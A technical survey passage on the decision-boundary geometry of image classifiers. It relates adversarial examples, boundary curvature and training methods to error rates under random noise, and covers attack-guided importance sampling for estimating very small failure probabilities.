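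For unequal noise, the result depends on nᵀΣn, the share of the noise variance that lies along r*. If r* has no special relation to the noise, this share is about 1/d and the usual factor of √d applies. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on 30,000 ImageNet images by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. At an error rate of 15%, they expected VGG-19 to tolerate noise between ½√d and 2√d times as long as r*. This was approximately right, but the ratio could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the direction of the boundary. With a flat boundary, a ratio above 2√d would mean that the noisy pixels carried less than about a quarter of the average squared weight in r*.

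### Local flatness

For curved boundaries, Franceschi and colleagues replace the touching balls with two planes parallel to the tangent plane at the design point, at distances (1 − γ)‖r*‖ and (1 + γ)‖r*‖ from x0. A classifier is locally approximately flat if, within a radius η of x0, it is correct on every input on the near side of the first plane and wrong on every input on the far side of the second. The boundary can have any shape between the planes.

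If practically all the noise stays within η, the error rate must lie between Φ(−(1 + γ)β) and Φ(−(1 − γ)β). For a first-order estimate of 1%, γ = 0.1 gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8%, and γ = 0.28 gives a range of about 0.15% to 4.7%. The second range is nearly the same as the earlier range for touching balls of radius 233.

This condition suits neural networks better than the condition on κ. It allows the folds of a ReLU network, where κ is infinite, and Franceschi and colleagues note that their results still hold if the noise satisfies it only with high probability. But it requires flatness over a large region. For a CIFAR-10 image and p = 1%, their theorem requires η to be at least 63(1 + γ) times ‖r*‖, although the noise reaches only about 24 times ‖r*‖. They do not measure γ for any network. Their evidence for the condition is a set of two-dimensional sections in random directions, which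 look almost straight, and the accuracy of their predictions.

They make most of these predictions for noise drawn uniformly from a ball in an ℓq norm, where q sets the kind of noise. With q = 1, the noise is concentrated in relatively few pixels. With q = ∞, it changes every pixel independently within a fixed range, much as rounding does. If distances are measured in the same norm, the ratio of the noise radius to the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to

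d^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q′ / ‖w‖₂, with 1/q + 1/q′ = 1

where w is perpendicular to the boundary. For q = 2, this is √d. For q = ∞, it can be anything from 1, for a classifier that uses a single pixel, to √d, for one that gives every pixel equal weight. A random w gives about 0.8√d. High dimension therefore protects a classifier against rounding errors only if its decision depends on many pixels.

Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant to a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, at an error rate of 1.5%. With the same constant, their formula closely predicted how much noise VGG-19 tolerated on 200 ImageNet images, for every norm they tried. It also predicted that the network would label most images the same after heavy rounding, for example to 3 bits, and a test on 8,000 images confirmed this. The agreement is again in the length of the noise. For q = 2, the fitted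 formula gives a length of 0.51√d · ‖r*‖, while a flat boundary gives 0.46√d · ‖r*‖. At the longer length, a flat boundary would produce 2.5% errors instead of 1.5%.

### Noise concentrated around an attack

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) examines whether the success of a fixed-radius attack such as PGD also indicates a risk under random noise of the same length. The evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image on a ResNet-50 and counted the image as a failure if any of them caused an error. Far fewer images failed under random noise than under the attacks, except at large radii.

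Rossolini connects random and worst-case perturbations by using noise biased towards an attack. Let v be the unit vector along the attack's perturbation, which has length r. Rossolini draws a Gaussian vector with mean c·v and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, rescales it to length r, and measures how often it causes an error. With c = 0, the noise has no preferred direction, and as c grows, it approaches the attack's perturbation. Rossolini calls this error rate the directional perturbation risk and writes c as κ, which does not denote curvature here.

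The reference value for the concentration is c = d^(1/4), about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. At this value, the angle between the noise and the attack is still about 87 degrees on ImageNet and 82 degrees on CIFAR-10. Rossolini tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and VGG-16) and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on 2,000 ImageNet images, with 256 noise samples per image, and two smaller networks on CIFAR-10 as a check.

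PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 87% to 100% of the ImageNet images, depending on the network and radius, but its average risk at the reference concentration was only 1% to 8%. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with a Euclidean radius of 2. FGSM takes one gradient step, and MI-FGSM takes several with momentum. PGN adds noise and a penalty related to curvature. DN, Rossolini's attack, averages gradients over noise concentrated around its current direction.

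| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference concentration | Concentration needed for 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.7% | 19.7% | 24 |
| PGN | 99.9% | 16.5% | 27 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |

Rossolini concludes that strong attacks such as PGD mostly find narrow, brittle failures that matter little under realistic noise, and that a weak attack such as FGSM can be more informative about robustness to such noise. On this view, an attack indicates a risk under random noise if errors persist at low concentrations. If errors appear only at high concentrations, the attack has found a corner case.

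The flat-boundary calculation suggests a different reading. If the attack points straight at a flat boundary, the risk is approximately

Φ(c − √d · ‖r*‖/r)

If an attack on an ImageNet network has length r = 2‖r*‖, then √d · ‖r*‖/r is 194, and the risk at c = 19 is practically zero, even though the error set is half of the input space. The risk at the reference concentration reaches 25% only when r is about 20 times ‖r*‖. A low directional risk can therefore occur with either a narrow error set or a very broad one.

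Under the flat-boundary formula, the risk for a single image climbs from 2% to 98% as c rises by about 4, so the average risk at a given c is close to the share of images for which √d · ‖r*‖/r is below c. DN's result would then mean that a quarter of the images have an error within a distance of about 0.1. PGD's low ranking may also be due to its direction, because PGD maximises the loss and so doesn't necessarily point toward the nearest part of the boundary. A direction at an angle to r* needs a higher concentration to produce the same risk. Narrow error regions could produce the same ranking, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

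If the decision boundary is flat, a successful attack of length r gives a lower bound on the error rate under much longer random noise. The nearest error is at most r away (‖r*‖ ≤ r), so Gaussian noise with σ = r/2.33 must cause errors at least 1% of the time. On ImageNet, that noise is 167 times as long as the attack.

Rossolini also compared how the images rank by risk under concentrated noise and under noise with no preferred direction. The rankings agreed well at low concentrations, less well at the reference value, and progressively less beyond it. Part of this decline may come from the sample size, since 256 samples are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and many images would tie at zero under noise with no preferred direction.

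At low concentrations, the network's confidence in its label for the clean image was a useful guide to risk. At c = 5, the network had classified most of the high-risk images with low confidence. For ViT-B, no image with confidence above 0.8 had a risk of 0.5 or more, even at c = 20. Confidence is known to be unreliable against worst-case attacks, but Rossolini suggests that it could still help identify the images most at risk from random noise.

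## How curved are the boundaries of trained networks, and how does training change them?

Whether the first-order estimate holds for a real classifier depends on how its boundary curves in about three thousand directions. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) finds theoretically that in untrained networks with random weights, the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which could make the estimate unreliable. The boundaries of trained networks are nearly flat in most directions. Researchers have mainly studied the few directions in which these boundaries curve strongly, but the noise error rate also depends on the sum of the slight curvatures in all the others.

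### Measuring curvature in thousands of dimensions

The principal curvatures come from H, the Hessian of the score difference f, and two gradients are enough to approximate its product with any vector v:

Hv ≈ (∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x)) / h

Building the whole matrix H takes one matrix-vector product per coordinate, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H finds the most strongly curved directions with far fewer products.

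The step h sets the scale of the measurement. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, deliberately keep h well above zero. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero at almost every input, so only a larger step detects any bending. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) instead measures the bending of a ReLU network's boundary by the angle between neighbouring flat pieces. Paiton and colleagues avoid the zero Hessian by training networks with ELU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU. This lets them compute exact curvatures, but only at single points.

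To exclude the direction r*, which is not tangent to the boundary, the calculation also multiplies H on both sides by P = I − nnᵀ, where n is the unit vector along r*. Several early papers print the formula with the gradient in place of n, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested that version on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius, and found enormous errors. They add that the earlier computations may still have been right in practice.

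They also report errors for the version with a normalised gradient, but these have a harmless cause. The projected matrix has one zero eigenvalue, for the direction r*, and the test counts it as a wrong curvature. On a sphere of radius 0.1 in five dimensions, the test compares this 0 with 10, which alone gives an average error of 2. This matches the figure in their table, so the other four curvatures must be correct.

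Many papers show two-dimensional slices instead, usually spanned by r* and a random tangent direction. The curvature in a random direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, with a weight of about 1/d on each, so a few strongly curved directions hardly affect it. If ‖r*‖κi were 1 in ten of the 3,071 tangent directions of the CIFAR-10 example and 0 in the others, the boundary in a typical random slice would have a radius of curvature of about 72 and would depart from a straight line by only 0.007 over a sideways distance of 1. Yet those ten directions would reduce the noise error rate from 1% to about 0.014%.

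### The spectrum near natural images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and the deeper Network in Network (NiN). For each of 1,000 validation images, they computed the curvatures at the nearest boundary point they could find, sorted them, and averaged the sorted lists. The large majority were close to zero. The boundary was clearly curved along a few directions, towards the image in some and away from it in others.

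The curvatures described as "approximately zero" are close to zero on a plot scaled to the largest curvatures. The slight bends in the earlier example, which lower the error rate from 1% to 0.14%, would be too small to see on that plot. The spectrum therefore rules out a boundary that bends strongly in most directions, but it doesn't settle whether the flat-boundary formula gives the right error rate.

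The sign of the average curvature is more informative. Fawzi and colleagues found more negative than positive curvature. Their detection algorithm subtracts the predicted class's score from the other class's score, the reverse of f, so negative curvature in their paper appears to mean that the boundary bends away from the image, which is positive in the convention used here. Paiton and colleagues, who also count bending towards the image as positive, describe the same bias in a conventionally trained ResNet-50. They found curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they examined.

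Such a bias tends to lower the noise error rate below the first-order estimate. The 2016 random-subspace experiment also gave some evidence of this bias for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

Part of the bias probably comes from measuring at the nearest point. On a wavy boundary, the point nearest to x0 tends to lie at the top of a bulge towards x0, where the surface curves away from x0 on all sides. The definition of r* also limits bending in only one direction, since ‖r*‖κi can't fall below −1 but can be arbitrarily large. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was flatter at points between two test images than at points between an image and its adversarial example, as expected if this explanation is right.

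### Detecting perturbed images from the sign

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same study, used the asymmetry to detect adversarial examples. Near natural images, the boundary bent away from the image on average in 97% of cases for LeNet and 94% for NiN. Near images perturbed by DeepFool, it bent towards the image in 96% of cases for LeNet and 93% for NiN.

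The reversal occurs because DeepFool stops just past the boundary. The boundary point nearest to the perturbed image is therefore almost the same as the one nearest to x0, but the two images lie on opposite sides of the boundary. A surface that bends away from x0 at that point bends towards the perturbed image.

Their detector estimates the mean curvature by averaging over random directions and over all the wrong classes. To save time, it uses derivatives at the image itself instead of at the boundary. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, it separated original from perturbed images with more than 95% accuracy at the best threshold. When the detector flags an image, it also takes the class with the highest curvature as the original label. This label was correct for 92% of perturbed images with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19.

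The detector depends on the attack stopping close to the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues lengthened the perturbations by factors of two and five, its accuracy fell. An attacker who knows about the detector can do the same, so the results are better evidence about the shape of boundaries than about security.

### Curved directions that images share

The strongly curved directions are partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best represented them. The boundary near validation images, which were not used to find these shared directions, was also much more curved in the leading ones than in random directions. The first few look like small, localised stripe patterns when displayed as pictures.

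These 200 directions span a subspace S with 6.5% of the input dimensions. A random vector has about √0.065, or 0.25, of its length in S, and Fawzi and colleagues measured 0.25. The fraction was 0.64 for adversarial perturbations with LeNet and 0.60 with NiN, but only about 0.1 for the difference between two natural images. LeNet also misclassified many more images when the noise lay within S than when noise of the same length lay outside it.

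Fawzi and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable in the directions where their boundaries curve. But the noise experiment would have come out the same way with flat boundaries. Because 0.64 of r* lies in S, noise confined to S has a component along r* about three times as large as that of equally long noise outside S. The shared directions clearly matter for robustness, but this experiment doesn't show how much of their effect is due to curvature.

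Shared curvature can explain universal perturbations, single changes that cause a network to mislabel many different images. Paiton and colleagues note that most of Moosavi-Dezfooli's earlier work on boundary curvature concerned these perturbations, which lie in a common subspace. Suppose the boundary bends towards x0 in a tangent direction v, with curvature κ below zero. A step of length s along v, with no component along r* at all, reaches the paraboloid when

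s = √(2‖r*‖/|κ|)

If ‖r*‖κ is −0.5, the step along v needed to cause an error is only twice as long as r*. The step works in either direction along v and for every image whose boundary bends in the same way, even if their r* differ. If the boundary were flat, no step along v would cause an error.

A network can have universal perturbations even though its boundary bends away from images on average, because an attacker needs only a few shared directions in which the boundary bends toward the images. Random noise has only a small component along any of these directions.

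### Linearity at three distances

Following earlier theory about random networks, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) distinguish three distance scales in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. The mesoscopic scale is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, and they argue that networks are almost linear at this scale. At the macroscopic scale, which covers distances between different images, networks are highly non-linear.

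Fawzi and colleagues had already found that a random mixture of two ImageNet images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The set of inputs with a given label is therefore not convex.

To test the mesoscopic scale, Melamed and colleagues moved away from each test image in 100 small steps and measured the change in gradient relative to its initial size:

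α = ‖∇N(x0) − ∇N(x0 + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x0)‖

Here N is the network's output and v is the displacement so far. The experiments used a WideResNet for CIFAR-100, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255. In random directions, α stayed very small, but it was larger in the direction of the gradient because small deviations accumulated along the way. The two datasets gave nearly the same average, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions.

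The result in random directions supports a linear approximation for weak noise. However, a displacement within 8/255 per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-100, while noise of σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54. Both networks had also been trained for robustness, so the experiment describes boundaries that this training had already changed.

The idea helps an attacker choose which wrong label to target. AutoAttack targets the nine classes with the highest scores after the correct one. For a linear classifier, the nearest boundary belongs to the class with the smallest ratio of score difference to gradient difference, and that class may have a low score. Melamed and colleagues rank the 100 highest-scoring classes by this ratio and attack the best nine. In two of their examples, the attack succeeded on the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores, after AutoAttack had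 failed on every class it tried. Across nine robust networks, their method lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points but ran three to five times faster. An analyst looking for the design point must also choose a class, and a wrong choice gives a β that is too large.

### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the boundary

Most work on training measures the curvature of the loss, because training algorithms already compute its gradient. The two curvatures are related but can behave very differently. With two classes, the usual loss is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−f)). Let q be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian of the loss:

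q(1 − q) ∇f ∇fᵀ − qH

The first term is present even if f is linear and the boundary is flat, and it produces curvature only in the direction of the gradient. The second term contains the curvature of the score function with its sign reversed, so a boundary that bends away from x0 tends to contribute negative curvature to the loss.

The loss also depends on the network's confidence. Multiplying all the scores of a linear classifier with f(x0) = 2 by 10 doesn't change the labels or the boundary, but it reduces the curvature of the loss at x0 by a factor of about 500,000 because q becomes almost zero. A confident enough network can therefore have low loss curvature at the clean image with any boundary shape.

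### What adversarial training does to curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They then trained the networks further on adversarial examples generated by DeepFool, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN. At 100 random test images, the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian were much smaller after this further training.

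The flatter loss made the networks harder to fool, though it also made strong attacks easier to find. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

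FGSM's single gradient step misses more than a third of the errors that 20 steps of PGD find on the original network, but only about a tenth on the fine-tuned network, because the gradient there hardly changes along the attack's path. An attack's estimate of β should therefore be more reliable for an adversarially trained network.

To explain why low curvature should help against attacks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss near x0 by a quadratic function. Let g be its gradient at x0, ν its largest Hessian eigenvalue (assumed positive), and c the increase in loss needed to change the label. They prove that

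‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

When ν is close to zero, the right-hand side is c/‖g‖, the distance for a linear loss. When νc/‖g‖² is 4, the right-hand side is half that distance. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The cosine would be 1 for a loss computed from perfectly linear scores, so the increase could also reflect the network's scores becoming more linear.

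This argument is about the largest curvature eigenvalue, because an attacker can choose the worst direction. Random noise samples all directions, so the error rate under noise depends much more on the sum of the eigenvalues. Training can reduce the largest eigenvalues substantially while changing the sum very little.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary itself in ten adversarial directions around each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and training method mattered more than architecture or accuracy on clean images. The flattening was large within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions and smaller within random subspaces. Average curvature in random subspaces is what matters for Gaussian noise, so the flattening is concentrated where it helps least against noise. They repeated the measurements on a larger WideResNet,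 using only 10 images because of the computation required, and found largely the same pattern.

### Training for low curvature directly

Flatter boundaries might be a cause of adversarial robustness or only a side effect of training for it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have a flat loss without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

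(1/h²) · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Averaged over standard normal vectors z, this penalty approximates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. Covering every direction would be slow, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE chooses z along directions in which the loss is likely to curve strongly.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

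| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude from this that lower curvature causes the increase in robustness. But the penalty acts on the loss, whose Hessian depends on the term q(1 − q)∇f∇fᵀ as well as the curvature of the scores. Smaller gradients can reduce that term, and they also move even a flat boundary farther away. The experiment therefore shows that a flatter loss is enough for considerable robustness, but not that a flatter boundary is responsible. The accuracies under attack also date from 2018 and were measured with a single kind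 of attack, and stronger attacks could lower them.

Later methods build low curvature into the network. Srinivas (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, starts from the chain rule. For two layers in one dimension, the second derivative of g(h(x)) is

g″(h) · h′² + g′(h) · h″

Each layer's curvature therefore reaches the output multiplied by the slopes of other layers, so a designer can limit the network's total curvature by limiting the curvature and slope of each layer. Srinivas replaces ReLU with the centred softplus, a smooth activation function whose curvature can be adjusted during training, and limits the slope of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. According to Srinivas, the resulting networks have much lower curvature and better adversarial robustness than standard ones, with similar accuracy, and need only a fraction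 of the computation of adversarial training.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same decomposition to guarantee a bound on curvature. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the sum of the layers' curvature bounds also bounds the curvature of the whole network. Training can penalise this sum directly. The bound holds everywhere, including in the region where noisy copies lie, unlike a measurement at one point.

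Low curvature also helps when combined with adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks often overfit, so their robustness on test images declines while their robustness on training images keeps rising. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent this. None of these methods has replaced adversarial training, which, according to Paiton and colleagues, is still widely considered the best defence.

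### Does worst-case training reduce errors under noise?

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the clean image. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 imply a median distance to the nearest error of slightly over 0.1 after ordinary training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. If the boundary were flat, this increase in distance would reduce the median image's error rate at σ = 0.1 from about 15% to less than one in a million.

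The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested made more errors under noise than its distance to the boundary predicted, so the real improvement is smaller than that distance suggests. Changes in curvature could contribute, because a boundary that bends away from the image protects against noise, and training removes that protection when it flattens the boundary.

A second possible reason is that adversarially trained networks have more kinds of error near each image, and noise can cause any of them. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong labels appeared in the 50 adversarial directions around each image and measured their diversity by entropy. Adversarial training increased this diversity for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on the ResNet-50 and for six on the WideResNet.

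Training against attacks makes networks more robust to noise partly by changing which frequencies they respond to. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) summarises evidence that attacks on ordinary networks tend to use fine, high-frequency patterns, and that networks trained against attacks rely less on these patterns. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a network that ignores high frequencies is exposed to less of it. This would also explain why the benefit does not extend to corruptions such as reduced contrast, which change an image mainly at low frequencies.

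Training can instead aim for a low noise error rate directly. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss over all permitted perturbations, averaged over the training images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that this is too conservative and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It proposes a criterion called probabilistic robustness, which allows a small proportion of perturbations to cause errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a later thesis that includes this work, says that the approach eases the trade-off between accuracy and robustness and needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

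In high dimension, if the boundary is flat, keeping the error rate under noise low requires a much smaller distance to the boundary than protecting against every perturbation of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, protection against every perturbation as long as typical noise requires a distance of 55σ. A distance of 2.33σ is enough to keep the error rate under that noise at 1%, and 4.75σ is enough for one error in a million. Achieving large worst-case distances through noise alone would therefore take extreme accuracy. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a distance of 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

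Systematic comparisons of these training methods are recent. *PRBench* (2025), which describes itself as the first benchmark for comparing them, scores 13 methods on adversarial robustness, probabilistic robustness, clean accuracy, generalisation and efficiency. The two kinds of robustness need separate scores because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Very small error rates are hard to reduce through training, as well as hard to measure. If a network mislabels one noisy copy of an image in a million, training that draws 100 copies per step will encounter an error only once in 10,000 steps on average. An attack can find the same error set in a few dozen gradient computations, but it doesn't directly measure how often noise would land there.

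## Can adversarial examples be used to estimate very small failure probabilities?

Estimating a small noise error rate p by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p noisy copies. The 10,000 copies per image that Han and colleagues drew are enough for an error rate of 1%, but an error rate of one in a million would take about 100 million.

Importance sampling can use the result of an attack to estimate p with far fewer copies. It draws noise from a different distribution, under which errors are common, and weights each error to correct for the change.

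### Sampling around the design point

In scaled coordinates, the design point is u* = r*/σ, at distance β from the origin. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run an attack to find r*, and set u* = r*/σ.
2. Draw N vectors u, each equal to u* plus a standard normal vector.
3. Run the classifier on x0 + σu for each of them.
4. Give each misclassified sample the weight exp(−u·u* + β²/2) and every other sample the weight 0. The average of the N weights is the estimate of p.

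The weight is the density of ordinary noise at u divided by the density of the shifted noise at u. The first is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2) and the second to exp(−‖u − u*‖²/2), and their ratio simplifies to the expression in step 4. The expected value of the estimate is p for any error set and any choice of centre, but a bad centre increases the number of samples needed, sometimes enormously.

If the boundary is flat, half of the samples are errors, and each weight depends only on the sample's component along r*. The variance of a single weight, relative to p², is

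e^(β²) · Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1

Dividing this by 0.1² gives the number of samples for a relative standard error of 10%.

| β | p | Plain sampling | Sampling around the design point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 9,900 | 270 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 540 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 690 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,200 |

The number of samples needed grows exponentially in β² for plain sampling, but only roughly in proportion to β for sampling around the design point. The input dimension d doesn't appear in the formula.

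If the boundary is flat, Φ(−β) gives the failure probability without any sampling. Importance sampling also works when the boundary is curved. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with ‖r*‖κi = 0.001 in every tangent direction, the first-order estimate is 1% and the true rate is 0.14%. About 500 samples around the design point would estimate the true rate with a relative standard error of 10%, without the second derivatives that Breitung's correction requires.

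### How accurate does the attack have to be?

An attack can overshoot the boundary in the right direction or move in a slightly wrong direction. Overshooting hardly matters for importance sampling. Suppose the true β is 4.75 and the attack moves along r* but overshoots the boundary by 10%. The first-order estimate from that distance would be about 12 times too low, but importance sampling centred on the same point would still give the right answer, with about 580 samples instead of 540.

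The second mistake requires many more samples. If the centre is off by a sideways distance s, measured in units of σ, the second moment of the weights increases by a factor of e^(s²). If the attack returns a point exactly on the flat boundary but 10% farther from x0 than the design point, that point lies 2.2σ to the side of the design point, and the number of samples rises from 540 to about 73,000. DeepFool's median distance on a WideResNet was almost three times the smallest one found. If the boundary were flat and β were 4.75, a centre on the boundary that much farther from x0 than the design point would multiply the number of samples by about 10⁷⁸.

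An analyst can partly correct the sideways error by centring the samples along the gradient at the point the attack found, instead of along the perturbation, because the gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary. This removes the error completely if the boundary is flat, but with a curved boundary it helps only if the gradient is similar at the design point and across the region that the noise reaches.

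### Results on classifiers, and the limit at ImageNet

Tit and Furon use adversarial attacks to guide importance sampling in this way. They tested their estimator on various MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and compared it with the first- and second-order methods and with cross-entropy importance sampling, which uses earlier rounds of simulation to learn where to sample. They report accurate estimates on both datasets, but acknowledge that the method relies on the attacks being effective and can't handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also emphasises that traditional reliability methods are difficult to apply to data with so many dimensions.

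The software package from Thales Group offers an importance-sampling estimator of the same type, alongside plain sampling and the first-order estimate. Users can search for the failure point with attacks or with other methods, such as a Newton search. The package can also repeat each experiment to measure the variance of the estimates, but if every search ends at the same wrong point, the estimates will agree and still be wrong.

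Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) avoided importance sampling altogether in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They rejected the cross-entropy method because importance sampling is "well known to scale poorly" with dimension. The flat-boundary formula does not depend on the dimension d, but it assumes that the centre is exactly right and that the spread of the noise is unchanged. In high dimension, small departures from either assumption greatly increase the number of samples needed.

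Suppose an analyst estimates the centre by averaging 1,000 noise vectors that caused errors. Each coordinate of the average has a random error of about σ/√1,000. Over all d coordinates, the squared sideways error is about d/1,000 in units of σ². For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates, this multiplies the number of samples needed by e^3.07, or about 22. For ImageNet, with 150,528 coordinates, the factor is about 10⁶⁵. Adjusting the spread has a similar effect. If the sampling noise is 1% too strong in every coordinate, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 5 × 10¹² on ImageNet.

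An attack avoids the first of these problems because it finds the centre from gradients instead of averages. But dimension also matters through curvature, which may explain why attack-guided sampling fails on ImageNet. Suppose that the boundary bends away from an ImageNet picture with ‖r*‖κi = 0.00005 in every tangent direction, and that the nearest error is σ away. The slight bends add up over 150,527 directions, so a typical noisy copy meets the boundary 4.76σ away, and the error rate is about one in a million. Samples centred on the design point are typically still 3.76σ short of the boundary. Only about one in 12,000 is an error, so estimating the error rate to 10% accuracy takes about 1.2 million samples. A set of 540 will probably contain no errors. On CIFAR-10, the same curvature in each direction would make almost no difference at this error rate.

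In this example the direction of r* is still right, so moving the centre outwards along r* until about half the samples are errors would bring the number of samples needed back to about 540. That wouldn't help if the errors that noise causes lay in directions unrelated to r*. This problem is more likely on ImageNet, because a noisy copy at β = 4.75 lies 82 times as far from x0 as the nearest error, compared with about 12 times on CIFAR-10.

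### A missed design point

If the attack misses a design point, the estimate can look precise and still be far too low, whereas an analyst can at least see that a noisy estimate is unreliable.

Suppose the error set has two flat boundaries, each at distance 4.75σ, and the shortest routes to them are perpendicular. Noise crosses each boundary with a probability of about one in a million, so p is about two in a million. An attack finds only one boundary, and the analyst draws 540 samples around that boundary's design point. About half of them are errors, and weighting them gives an estimate of one in a million with an apparent relative error of 10%. The chance that at least one sample lands beyond the other boundary is about 1 in 1,800.

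The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare samples behind the second boundary offset the underestimates from runs that miss it. Their weights average 1, while a sample behind only the first boundary has a weight of at most 0.000013. A single weight of 1 among 540 samples would raise the estimate to about 0.2%, 900 times too high. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ samples, compared with 5 × 10⁷ for plain sampling.

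The estimate is worse if the attack misses the closer boundary. If the attack finds a boundary at 5.75σ and misses an unrelated one at 4.75σ, the estimate will almost always be near 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn more generally in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that, because learned systems are black boxes, importance sampling loses its efficiency guarantee and can underestimate the risk without any diagnostic detecting it. Their framework aims to restore a statistical guarantee. In later work on autonomous vehicles, Arief, Cen and colleagues write that the leading method with such a guarantee computes an upper bound on the true risk under certain conditions, which limits its practical use. They propose training a neural network to construct an efficient sampler instead.

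A simple precaution for a ten-class classifier is to run a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong labels and sample around all nine results. This would find the missed boundary in the example if that boundary belonged to a different wrong label. It doesn't protect against two separate stretches of boundary with the same label, or against an attack that fails for one of the labels.

### Listing every dominating point

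*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the attack with a search that can't miss a design point. The method uses dominating points. In scaled coordinates, each dominating point a has a half-space, the set of all u with u·a ≥ ‖a‖², which is everything on the far side of the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. The point a must be the error nearest to the origin within its own half-space. Together, the half-spaces must cover the whole error set, and removing any point from the list must break one of these conditions.

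A convex error set has only one dominating point, the design point. Otherwise, the search proceeds step by step:

1. Find the error with the highest noise density, which is the design point.
2. Exclude the half-space behind it.
3. Find the densest error among those that remain, exclude its half-space too, and continue until no errors are left.

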